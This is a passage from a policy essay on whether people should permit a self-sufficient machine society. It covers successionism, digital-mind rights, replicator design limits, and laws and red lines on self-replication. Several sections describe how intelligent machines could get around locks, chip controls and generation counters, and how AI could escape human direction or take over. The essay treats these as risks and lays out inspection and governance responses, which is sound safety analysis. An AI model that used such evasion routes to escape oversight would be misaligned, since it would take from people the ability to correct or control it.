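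Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism but don't estimate how likely it is or how fast it would work. Oil states are imperfect evidence for it. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth, perhaps because it was a democracy before it found oil, but it also still needs its people to work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while people still did essential jobs, they would keep some of their power, but a self-sufficient machine society would no longer need people for those jobs.

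A serious objection to permission under human direction is that very few humans might do the directing. A dictator who held the only off switch would satisfy the definition. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and William MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might even have an advantage in an industrial explosion. Binder calculates that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, which a regime could turn into weapons.

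### What people would gain

The best argument for allowing such a society is that it could end poverty. Binder thinks that within a decade or so of full automation, everyone could live like a wealthy American. The poorest people have the most to gain, so they would also lose the most if richer countries refused on their behalf.

However, much of this wealth doesn't require self-sufficiency. Automating 95% of the work could allow output to grow up to twentyfold. Binder says universal wealth would take more than ten times today's output, but not how much more, so twentyfold growth might not be enough. People could still become much richer while deliberately keeping some essential jobs, if enough of them were willing and able to do those jobs. The main drawback is that their economy would grow more slowly than that of any rival who automated everything.

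Human direction also allows people to correct mistakes in principle. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would work in practice, because AI labour may be too fast and complicated for people to oversee. Competition would also discourage oversight, because a company that checked every decision would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that checked every decision might fall behind in a war.

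### Machines as successors

Some people would welcome an independent machine society, even one that replaced humanity. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligent machines to children who eventually set out on their own while their parents fade away.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI through rewards), gave a four-step argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

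1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI or technologically augmented humans will inevitably succeed us, and he thinks we should be proud of this. Animals and people reproduce without understanding how their own minds work, while designed minds could understand and improve themselves. He regards the change from reproduced to designed minds as one of the great transitions in the history of the universe.

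Even if all four steps are right, they show only that succession will happen, not that it would be good or that people should speed it up. The fourth step is also doubtful as a general rule, since the cleverest people rarely run countries. However, the gap in intelligence between people and future AI could be far larger than any gap between people.

Patel accepted all four steps but still wasn't reassured. Sutton suggested that we could choose to see AI as our offspring. Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and nobody would want to hand the future to them. He added that someone who disliked the tsar still had good reason to ask what kind of revolution was being proposed. Patel would treat AI as good parents treat children, teaching it to be honest and to refuse harmful requests without planning its whole life. Sutton doubted that everyone could agree on universal values but agreed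 that change should be voluntary, which is a large concession because replacing humanity could hardly be voluntary for everyone.

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella makes a moral claim rather than a prediction like Sutton's. He thinks people have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside, according to Shapiro's *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026). Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on creating such a "Worthy Successor". One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, insisted that AI could remain a tool that helps people flourish.

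*Should The Future Be Human?* suggests that a worthy successor would need consciousness, separate individuals, and an interest in things like art and philosophy. Some of these interests would follow from almost any goal. A machine that wanted only paperclips would still study physics to make more of them, but it might have no use for music. A self-sufficient society needs science and engineering to survive, but it could lack all the other traits of a worthy successor.

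Others oppose replacing humans even with a worthy successor. *why i am not a successionist* argues for a future for our actual descendants, even one with less total well-being, and accepts an AI heir only if human extinction is nearly certain anyway. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, also opposes replacing people and considers human control essential. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, warns that the debate overlooks people who reject replacement by AI but want to become machines themselves. Their plans might also leave no ordinary humans.

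It is hard to tell how common these views are. In Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier calls the believers few but highly influential. A milder position, that a benevolent AI should rule over living people, seems to have more support. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that many people in San Francisco consider it one of the better outcomes. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports such a handover, and adds that the general public strongly opposes it.

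### Whether anyone would be there

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined a society with advanced technology and great wealth but no conscious beings to enjoy it, which he called "a Disneyland without children". If an unconscious machine society replaced humanity, nobody would be left to benefit or be harmed. The society could still pass every test of self-sufficiency, because copying, closure and growth don't require consciousness.

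If the machines are conscious, keeping them under human direction becomes harder to defend. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports Sutton's view that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. Refusing to allow their society would be easier to defend, since beings that never exist can't suffer or complain. But people who think it good to create happy lives would count that refusal as an enormous loss.

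Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The median estimates were a 90% chance that computers could be conscious in principle, a 40% chance that conscious ones would exist by 2040, and a 65% chance by 2100. Respondents were very unsure and disagreed about whether such minds would have good or bad lives overall, with a slight lean towards good. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take the idea of conscious computers seriously.

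The number of conscious AIs could also grow so quickly that society would have little time to work out how to treat them. Survey respondents were asked to suppose that the first conscious AI arrived by 2040. Their median estimate was that, within five years, such minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion people.

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest some minimum standards in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Conscious machines should be able to express their interests freely, refuse tasks for good reasons and ask to leave their situation. But a developer could train a machine never to complain. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) therefore argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that consent is not enough. An employer could copy one unusually obedient mind to create a huge underclass whose members had all agreed to their treatment. Bostrom and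 Shulman would avoid creating any mind likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation.

Safety measures such as constant monitoring and shutdown could also harm conscious machines. Bostrom and Shulman propose saving copies of early AI systems so that people can compensate them once the danger has passed. This would make it easier to treat the systems fairly without relaxing safety measures now, though it assumes that a later society will provide the compensation.

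### Votes, money and copying

Suppose people decided that conscious machines deserved equal rights. An AI that started with 1,000 copies and doubled them every month would have 131 million after 17 months. In a country with 100 million human voters, it could then win every election.

A basic income would fail in a similar way. If the country shared $5 trillion a year equally among 100 million people, each would receive $50,000. With 9.9 billion digital minds added, everyone would receive $500, which might be enough for a digital mind but not for a person. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that sharing the money according to need would be no better for people, since the sum that keeps a person alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

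One proposal is to change the rules on reproduction and voting. If people could make a baby every few minutes out of garden waste, governments would surely limit how many they had. Parents might have to set aside enough money to support each child, or apply for a permit. A person who could make adult duplicates might have to share one vote with all of them. Under that rule, an AI with 131 million copies would have the same voting power as an AI with one copy.

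Rules on copying would apply to anyone who could copy themselves, so they are easier to justify than a rule that humans always count for more than machines. Shulman and Bostrom worry that a simple preference for humans could resemble past doctrines of racial supremacy. But even fair rules on copying wouldn't protect humans from machines that became much richer. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue, but note that some rights could make a takeover easier.

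Shulman and Bostrom also argue that digital minds might get far more well-being than people from the same resources, because they would be cheaper to run, could think faster and might feel more intense pleasure. If only total well-being mattered, people should give them everything. Shulman and Bostrom instead suggest a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and people get 0.01%. Digital minds would do almost as well as if they had everything, and people could still be very rich if the economy had grown enough.

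On Earth, a 0.01% share would be too little for people. Waste heat limits energy use on Earth to roughly 500 times its present level, and 0.01% of that is a twentieth of what people use today. Until the machines have expanded far into space, people would need a much bigger share than the compromise gives them. Bostrom and Shulman later mention 10% as one possible minimum, which would be ample.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to treat one being with an enormous capacity for well-being as equivalent to an enormous number of ordinary beings. Someone might accept that a billion minds matter more in total than one person, but still deny that any number of small benefits to them could justify letting that person starve.

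Any division would also have to last after machines outnumbered people and could overrule them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement. That requires reliable control over what AI wants, which developers don't yet have. It also raises the question of whether it is fair to design someone to accept a smaller share than they could otherwise take.

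### The argument for waiting

If people permit a machine society, they may not be able to change their minds once it can defend itself and no longer needs them. Refusing for now keeps the choice open until they know more, a benefit economists call option value.

Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the wish to reverse them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some decisions made during a period of very fast progress could settle the long-run future, and that not all of them can wait until AI is good enough to help. The legal status of digital people is likely to be one of these decisions. By default they would have no rights, and almost nobody has worked out which rights they should have.

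Waiting could mean more deaths, since about 60 million people die each year and a richer world with better medicine could save some of them. A delay may also make things worse. In Caviola and Saad's survey, opinion on banning digital minds until 2040 was mixed but slightly favourable. Supporters wanted time to prepare, while opponents feared that the first digital minds would then appear when more was at stake. A ban could also become permanent if the authority that enforced it grew too powerful to remove.

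How much harm a delay does depends on whose interests count. Ten years is a tiny part of a future that may last millions of years, but it could be the rest of an 80-year-old's life.

### A worked comparison

The following numbers are purely illustrative. They show how the verdict depends on the assumptions, and they are not estimates.

| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| The world goes on much as it is | 0 |
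| People share in the abundance | +20 |
| People lose everything | −100 |
| Conscious machines live well in their own society | +60 |

Let r be the chance that people lose control of a machine society they direct, and c the chance that the machines are conscious. If people lose control, they lose everything, and the machines become independent. Conscious machines that stay under human direction count as 0, since experts disagree about whether their lives would be good. Independence doubles the risk to people, who could no longer correct mistakes. The expected scores are

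directed = 20 − 120r + 60rc

independent = 20 − 240r + 60c.

Refusal scores 0. Suppose also that a ten-year delay would halve r and reveal whether machines are conscious, so people could then choose the best option. The table subtracts either 5 or 10 points for the delay.

| Chance of losing control | Chance of consciousness | Refuse | Directed | Independent | Delay (costs 5) | Delay (costs 10) |
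|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0 | 14.3 | 14.0 | 17.7 | 12.7 |
| 30% | 10% | 0 | −14.2 | −46.0 | 1.2 | −3.8 |
| 5% | 80% | 0 | 16.4 | 56.0 | 57.6 | 52.6 |
| 30% | 80% | 0 | −1.6 | −4.0 | 30.6 | 25.6 |

If delay carries a 5-point penalty, it is the best option in every row. If the penalty is 10 points, direction is best in the first row, refusal in the second and independence in the third. Delay is still best by a wide margin in the last row, where better information is most valuable because both the danger and the possible benefit are large.

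How good or bad the machines' lives are matters as much as the chance that they are conscious. In the third row, changing the value of their lives from +60 to −60 cuts the score for independence from 56 to −40, while direction still scores 11.6. Someone who gives machine experience no weight will always prefer direction to independence, because independence then only adds risk.

The case for delay also depends on how much progress researchers make during those ten years. In the first row, waiting is worth up to 8.4 points, of which 5.7 come from making the machines safer and 2.7 from learning whether they are conscious. If researchers made no progress on either problem, people would face the same choice ten years later and would have lost something by waiting.

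## Limits that can be built into the machines

If people choose to delay a machine society, or to keep one under their direction, they will want machines that can't become self-sufficient without permission. The long-term aim of molecular nanotechnology is to make products molecule by molecule, using microscopic machinery. Researchers in the field wrote design rules for self-copying machines before anyone could build one.

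### Runaway replicators

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned that such machinery might escape and multiply. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, he imagines artificial bacteria that can eat almost anything, spread on the wind and destroy the living world within days. This danger became known as the "gray goo" problem.

The computer scientist Bill Joy brought the danger to a wide public in an April 2000 essay for Wired magazine. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous research in biotechnology, computing and nanotechnology, as Hughes (2007) recounts in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*. The campaign group ETC later called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, objects that even a 99.99% effective ban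 would leave the technology to the few who evaded it. Carbon, the likely raw material, is also much easier to get than uranium.

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated how fast self-copying machines could consume all living matter and whether anyone would notice in time. The smallest plausible machine would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed them, the descendants of one machine could use up all the carbon in living things in about two hours. They would need about a month to cover the Earth by drifting on the wind from a single place, but only six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced places.

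Heat sets a tighter limit. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of these machines releases 100 megajoules. Living things weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms in total, so consuming them all would release roughly 5 × 10²³ joules. Over 20 months that is about 10,000 terawatts, or 500 times the rate at which people use energy now. The table shows how long the last doubling must take to keep the Earth below a given temperature. (The model ignores greenhouse gases, so it starts from an average of 8 °C.)

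| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 megajoules per kilogram | Last doubling at 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | about 20 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 47 °C | 6 to 7 weeks | 1 hour |
| 100 °C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Fast replicators would produce enough heat to be detected. Slower ones might escape thermal detection for years, but they would have to consume between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter each year just to outpace regrowth. Freitas concludes that vigilant monitoring would catch every kind of runaway replicator early. He recommends satellite searches for hot spots, research on defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves.

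That conclusion seems too confident. The last column of the table shows what happens if the machines waste a thousand times less energy, though no known design could do this. Freitas also considers solar-powered dust that multiplies in the air. Less than two days after release, it would block 1% of sunlight, about the smallest dimming that current instruments can detect. Complete darkness would follow three and a half hours later. Installing better dust monitors beforehand might give an earlier warning.

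Heat would be a poor way to find a secret factory. NASA's design for a lunar factory needed 1.7 megawatts of power, and on Earth its heat would look like that of any other industrial building. But factories that double in a year rather than in 100 seconds would give inspectors much more time to find them by other means.

### The Foresight Guidelines

The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler founded, held a workshop in California in February 1999 to draft safety rules. Its members later invited Joy to discuss a draft, and he suggested that developers should have to carry insurance. Freitas and Merkle, who also helped with the drafting, set out the version of 2000. Its main technical rules are these:

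1. An artificial replicator must be unable to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment.
2. It should depend on an artificial fuel or component that doesn't exist in nature, so that a machine that escapes soon runs out.
3. It should need instructions from outside. In a "broadcast architecture", the machine has no blueprint of its own and stops building when its operator stops transmitting.
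4. It should be unable to evolve. If it does carry a blueprint, encryption should ensure that a single copying error scrambles the whole file, so a mutant can't build anything.

The first rule is the goal, and the other three are ways to achieve it. The fourth has little downside if copying is accurate, because few copies would be scrambled. The Guidelines also recommend termination dates, after which a machine stops working, and audit trails that record what each machine has made.

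Compliance with the rules was voluntary. In the 2004 version, the Foresight Institute asked researchers, companies and governments to score themselves from 0 to 5 on each rule. Jacobstein admits that a determined and sophisticated adversary could get around most such controls. In a society of intelligent machines, the machines could be that adversary. The rules work best for preventing accidents with machines too simple to understand what is restraining them.

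### Manufacturing without free-standing replicators

In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that nanotechnology doesn't need a machine that can copy itself. According to the Foresight Institute, which added the argument to its Guidelines that year, it is simpler and more efficient to combine specialised tools in a factory. Small tools make small parts, and other tools join these into larger ones. A tool removed from the factory is harmless because it can't do anything alone.

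This is a good answer to gray goo, but it would not prevent a self-sufficient machine society, because no single machine in one has to copy itself. The Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* argues that self-replication is a poor criterion for judging whether a system could run out of control or fall into the wrong hands. Closure is a better criterion for a machine society.

In 2003 and 2004, Tihamer Toth-Fejel led a study at General Dynamics, funded by NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts, of how hard it would be to design a useful self-replicating machine. The team designed a system of movable modules that together would form a limited universal constructor, and concluded that it would be less complex than a Pentium 4 processor. The Foresight Institute's *Study finds self-replicating nanomachines feasible* reports that the team also examined designs that would meet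 the Guidelines, and quotes Foresight's president, Christine Peterson, welcoming their compliance.

Peterson's verdict is weak evidence that the rules would work. The team produced only a preliminary design, so there was no finished machine on which to test whether the rules could be broken. Peterson's institute had written the rules with help from Robert Freitas, a consultant on the study. The team also regarded fully independent replication from raw materials as extremely difficult and possibly undesirable, so its design didn't include that case, which is the hardest.

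### Applying the rules to factories and robots

*To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (Ellery and Eiben) adapts several of these rules to a self-replicating lunar factory, and *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) adds a limit on generations. Neither work deals with a machine society on Earth. The table shows which limits come from these works and which are inferences from the nanotechnology rules. The discussion below of costs on Earth, ways around each limit and the work of inspectors is also inference, except where it names a source.

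| Limit | Nanotechnology rule | Basis for applying it to large machines |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld component | Supplied fuel or part | Ellery and Eiben for the Moon, inference for Earth |
| Outside key for each copy | Instructions from outside | Inference |
| Fixed number of generations | Termination dates | Ellery for space, inference for Earth |
| Separate sites for mining and assembly | No free-standing replicator | Inference |

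The rule against evolution is the hardest to transfer. Encryption can stop random copying errors from producing working mutants, but it can't stop an engineer, human or machine, from writing a new design. Ellery and Eiben would also prevent the lunar machines from learning, by fixing the connections in their control circuits in advance. They admit the circuits would still need some adjustment because no two come out alike. An inspector could compare a robot's software with an approved copy. A ban on learning might suit a digging robot, but not a society that has to keep developing new technology.

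### A withheld component

Ellery's lunar machines would depend on salt from Earth to make certain magnets, silicone plastics and oils. Ellery and Eiben add a second limit, a central store on the Moon of the tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium needed for tool steel and vacuum-tube cathodes. Cutting off either supply would stop the machines from making new copies, but existing machines would keep running until they wore out.

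Neither switch would work on Earth, because the sea contains plenty of salt and people already mine all four metals. The machines would instead have to depend on a component that is hard to make, and advanced chips are the obvious choice. Whoever supplied the chips would control how fast the society could grow.

The drawback is that people would have to maintain a whole chip industry and its skilled staff even after machines could do the work more cheaply. A war or a strike at the chip plants would also cut off the supply of chips to machines that people relied on.

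A capable society could stockpile chips, redesign its robots to use cruder ones, or learn to make its own. If it had ten years' supply in storage, it would have ten years to learn how to make them, so limiting its stocks matters as much as controlling its supply. An inspector could check for other sources by comparing the number of chips delivered with the number in use or storage. If suppliers had delivered a million robot controllers and taken back 50,000 broken ones, there should be 950,000 in robots and warehouses. If the inspector counted 1.1 million working robots, someone else would be making controllers.

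### An outside key for each copy

In a robot factory, the equivalent of a broadcast would be a lock in each new robot's controller. The robot wouldn't start until an office run by people sent a key for that particular machine.

At ten million robots a year, which Denain and Rivière consider plausible by the end of 2030, the office would have to issue a key every three seconds. No one could check each robot properly at that rate, so the office would end up approving robots in huge batches or leaving the decision to AI. Keys for new factories would be more practical. If each factory made 10,000 robots a year, a thousand factories could make all ten million, and people could inspect each factory before unlocking it. Either way, the office would have enormous power, and a fault there could stop production everywhere.

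A microscopic machine without a memory can't keep the instructions it receives, but an AI that runs a factory can record its instructions, and an AI that can design robots doesn't need any. Such an AI could also make controllers without locks. An inspector would pick robots at random and look up their serial numbers in the office's log. A copied number would show up as two robots with the same identity, but the inspector might have to take a controller's chip apart to discover that it has no lock.

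### A fixed number of generations

Ellery borrows this limit from human cells. The ends of their chromosomes, called telomeres, get shorter with each division, and the cells eventually stop dividing. Ellery's machine would have a row of blank memory cells. Each time it began a new generation, it would physically remove one cell, and its offspring would inherit the shortened row. When the row was used up, copying would stop. If every machine makes r copies in each generation, one machine grows after i generations to

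P = (1 + r)ⁱ.

With two copies per generation and 13 generations, that is 3¹³, or about 1.6 million machines.

A second counter must limit each machine to two copies per generation. If it failed in the first machine and every descendant inherited the fault, each machine could make three copies per generation, for a total of 4¹³, or about 67 million, machines. Ellery compares this to cancer and proposes a backup, a stored computer virus that would disable the control circuits of any machine that started a third copy.

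The limit also prevents the machines from replacing those that wear out. If each generation took a year and machines lasted ten, the last of them would wear out about 23 years after the first began copying. People would then have to supply a new seed. That might suit a construction project on the Moon, but it would be a nuisance in an industry that people depended on every day.

Intelligent machines could build offspring with a longer row, or with no counter at all. Inspectors would need to open some machines and check the counters against birth records. A working machine from the fourteenth generation would prove that someone had broken the limit.

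### Separate sites for mining and assembly

The industrial version of Phoenix and Drexler's idea would put mining, parts production and assembly at different sites, each with specialised machines that couldn't do the others' work. Different owners or countries could run the sites.

Ellery and Eiben consider a more drastic version, in which one central plant builds all the replicators, but reject it as impractical because it gives up most of the benefit of self-replication. They also warn that central supply points would become traffic bottlenecks as the machines multiplied. Keeping sites separate would be less of a burden on Earth, where mines and factories are usually far apart already, but for the same reason it would change little. The sites could still form a closed economy together unless people controlled the transport between them or ran at least one essential site.

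General-purpose robots would weaken this limit further, since a robot that can learn any job could work in a mine one month and on an assembly line the next. However, violations would be fairly easy to see, because a smelter beside a robot factory and regular deliveries of ore are hard to hide.

### Several limits at once

Ellery and Eiben recommend using several limits together and compare them to the layers of air defence around a fleet. If four limits each had a 10% chance of failing within ten years, independently of the others, the chance of all four failing in that time would be one in 10,000.

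For a machine society on Earth, these limits wouldn't be independent of one another. The withheld component would be a chip, and the lock and the generation counter would probably be built into it. A society with its own chip plant could therefore escape all three limits at once, leaving only the separation of sites. Better AI would also make the limits easier to get around.

Ellery and Eiben argue that partial control is more dangerous than none because it creates an illusion of control. Their claim seems too strong if people know how long a limit is likely to last, since even a few years' delay could be useful. But the warning is fair for locks and counters that nobody has tried to break. People could test these limits before relying on them by giving an AI the design of a locked controller and seeing how long it takes to produce one that works without the lock. Inspectors with limited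 time should start with the chip plants.

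## Laws, agreements and how they could be enforced

Inspectors need legal authority to enter a chip plant, count what it makes and shut it down. The best-known AI laws, in California, New York and the European Union, regulate AI models and products, and none of them has a rule about industry that can build itself.

### What the law covers now

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evading its developer's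 or user's control.

A company could build a fully closed industry in California and still comply with this law, as long as the AI in charge followed instructions. If people lost their influence gradually over ten years, there would be no single incident to count. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which could include a machine industry built for the army.

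New York's RAISE Act is much like California's law. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies California's definitions but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

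The EU's AI Act comes slightly closer to addressing self-building machines. One of its introductory passages, the European Commission's *Recital 110*, lists risks from models that control physical systems, interfere with critical infrastructure or make copies of themselves. But a recital only explains the purpose of a law, and this one refers to copies of models, not of physical machines.

The robots themselves come under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a recent amendment moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines out of the AI Act and into this regulation. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add them. Manufacturers must meet the safety rules before they sell a machine or put it into service, so the rules should also cover robots that a factory builds for its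 own use. However, the rules mainly address whether a machine could hurt someone, so a million robots could comply with all of them and still form a machine society together.

The laws that already affect self-building industry most are ordinary ones, such as those on planning permission, mining licences and pollution limits. They apply to each site separately, and nobody is responsible for assessing the sites' combined effect.

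### Responsibility in space

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes a country responsible for all its national activities in space, including those of private companies, and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. On Earth, a country isn't normally responsible under international law for what a private company does unless it directs or controls the company. If an American company landed a self-replicating factory on the Moon, the United States would have to supervise the factory and, on the most natural reading of the treaty, every copy it made.

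The copies fit less well into the rest of the treaty. Article VII makes a country liable for damage caused by objects it launches, but a factory built on the Moon from lunar soil was never launched. Article VIII protects the ownership of launched objects, including those "constructed on a celestial body". This may answer NASA's question about who would own the copies, though a lawyer could argue that it covers only objects assembled from parts brought from Earth. Article II forbids countries to claim territory on the Moon, but factories that doubled in number every two years would occupy a lot of land without any country claiming it.

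Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty would help inspectors because it opens installations on the Moon to visits from other countries, provided the visitors give advance notice and open their own installations in return. The treaty doesn't deal with machines that belong to nobody. Responsibility for an independent machine society would presumably stay with the country that had authorised the seed, even if that country could no longer control the machines.

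### Red lines on self-replication

Several public statements on AI mention self-replication. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which came out of a conference of AI researchers, call for strictly controlling, rather than banning, AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their "quality or quantity". This wording could cover both software and physical machines, but an economy that became self-replicating through ordinary automation might fall outside it, because nobody would have designed it to replicate.

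Scientists meeting in Beijing in March 2024 agreed on a list of things AI should never do, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), would forbid any AI system to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The scientists mainly meant software, since they wanted governments to enforce the rule by registering models and training runs. Software that copied itself to another computer without that approval would break the rule even if it still depended on people for chips and power.

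The word "assistance" in the Beijing rule could matter a great deal for factories, though. A self-sufficient society can by definition copy itself without human help, so on a literal reading it would break the rule even if every government had approved it.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, is looser. It asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. In the questions and answers published with the French version, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, the organisers give a ban on self-replication "without explicit human authorization" as an example, but they don't endorse any particular red line. Under that wording, an official's approval could be enough to permit a machine society. The organisers seem to mean software, because they cite forecasts of AI spreading over the internet.

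A red line about infrastructure might be more useful. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists "autonomous control of critical infrastructure" among the subjects participants raised. Machines that ran the power stations people rely on would cross that line well before they were self-sufficient. But infrastructure isn't among the six subjects that the organisers of the Global Call say came up at all their workshops.

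### The 2026 proposals to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) called for AI models to be improved more slowly so that work on their risks could keep up.

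In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses each of them: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier in general. The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI*.

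On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree to limit how much smarter than people AI can become and to require safeguards before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

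These proposals would limit how capable AI becomes, or how quickly, but not the number of robots or factories. This leaves a large gap, because an industrial explosion doesn't require superintelligence. Binder's estimate of yearly doubling assumes neither new technology nor AI that improves itself to superintelligence. OpenAI's limits would allow ten million robots with the skills of a good electrician, and Amodei's waiting period would never apply if those robots kept running on the same model.

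The proposals would still help indirectly by delaying AI that can run a chip plant without human engineers. Evaluators at AI companies could also test for that ability, which would give governments some warning before anyone built the factories.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", while the Chinese government said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). If both governments took the Chinese phrase literally, they would have to forbid an independent machine society but could allow one under human direction. Trump gave no details of the guardrails, so it's hard to know whether they would affect factories.

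### Where people could stop construction

Even without a new law, a growing machine industry would need several things that people can refuse to supply.

| Point of control | Who can refuse | What inspectors could check | How an operator could get around a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip plants | Chipmakers, their suppliers and governments | Deliveries of chips and lithography machines | Stockpile chips or use cruder ones |
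| Precision parts | Makers of gears, screws and sensors | Unusually large orders | Build its own parts factories |
| Land | Councils, voters and landowners | Construction, using satellite images | Go somewhere else |
| Grid connections | Grid companies and regulators | Applications and power use | Build its own power supply |

Chip plants are the best place to apply control because they are few and very hard to replace. Controlling precision parts could work for a few years. Gear production limits the world to about 500,000 humanoids a year, and Denain and Rivière estimate that supplies of torque sensors and precise position sensors would allow about 1.25 million. But they think gear production could plausibly grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand soared. Controlling these parts would also need China's cooperation, since much of the supply chain is in Chinese manufacturing clusters. Controlling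 cameras would be useless because the world makes 7 billion a year.

Large robot factories would be hard to hide. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet (10 square kilometres) of factory space, by Denain and Rivière's figures. That is roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

Local voters can refuse data centres. On 3 November 2026 they decided 41 ballot measures on data centres in 10 American states and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents were worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution, which are reasons to vote no even for people who don't believe in AI takeover.

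The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The votes may have worked perfectly well for the residents of the other towns. But a company that needs one site can lose almost every vote and still build, and most towns didn't vote at all. Local refusals can determine where a machine society grows, but they could prevent it from growing only if they covered every suitable place.

### Would some country always say yes?

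Binder thinks governments will never all refuse self-building robots, because "someone would say yes." If one American state bans the robots, the factories will move to a neighboring state, which will get the profits. If the United States refuses them and China doesn't, China will end up with a far larger industrial base. Even if both refused, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots, and the temptation would never go away.

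A simple calculation supports this. Suppose each of 190 countries had a 2% chance of saying yes in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would do so within a year is

1 − 0.98¹⁹⁰ = 98%.

A small country willing to host robot factories might still have to import every chip, so its suppliers could stop it. If only five countries were able to build a complete machine industry, the chance that at least one would allow it would be about 10% within one year and 64% within ten. Concentrated chip production therefore makes a ban last longer, though probably not forever. The actual odds also depend on how countries influence each other, since one country's approval would put pressure on the others.

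History gives some support to both sides. The Global Call points out that inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared chemical weapon, more than 72,000 tonnes of them. However, countries lost very little by giving up chemical weapons compared with what they would lose by giving up an economy that doubles every year. Nuclear weapons may be a fairer comparison, because they offered a real advantage. After eighty years, nine countries have them, but many others that could have built them did not.

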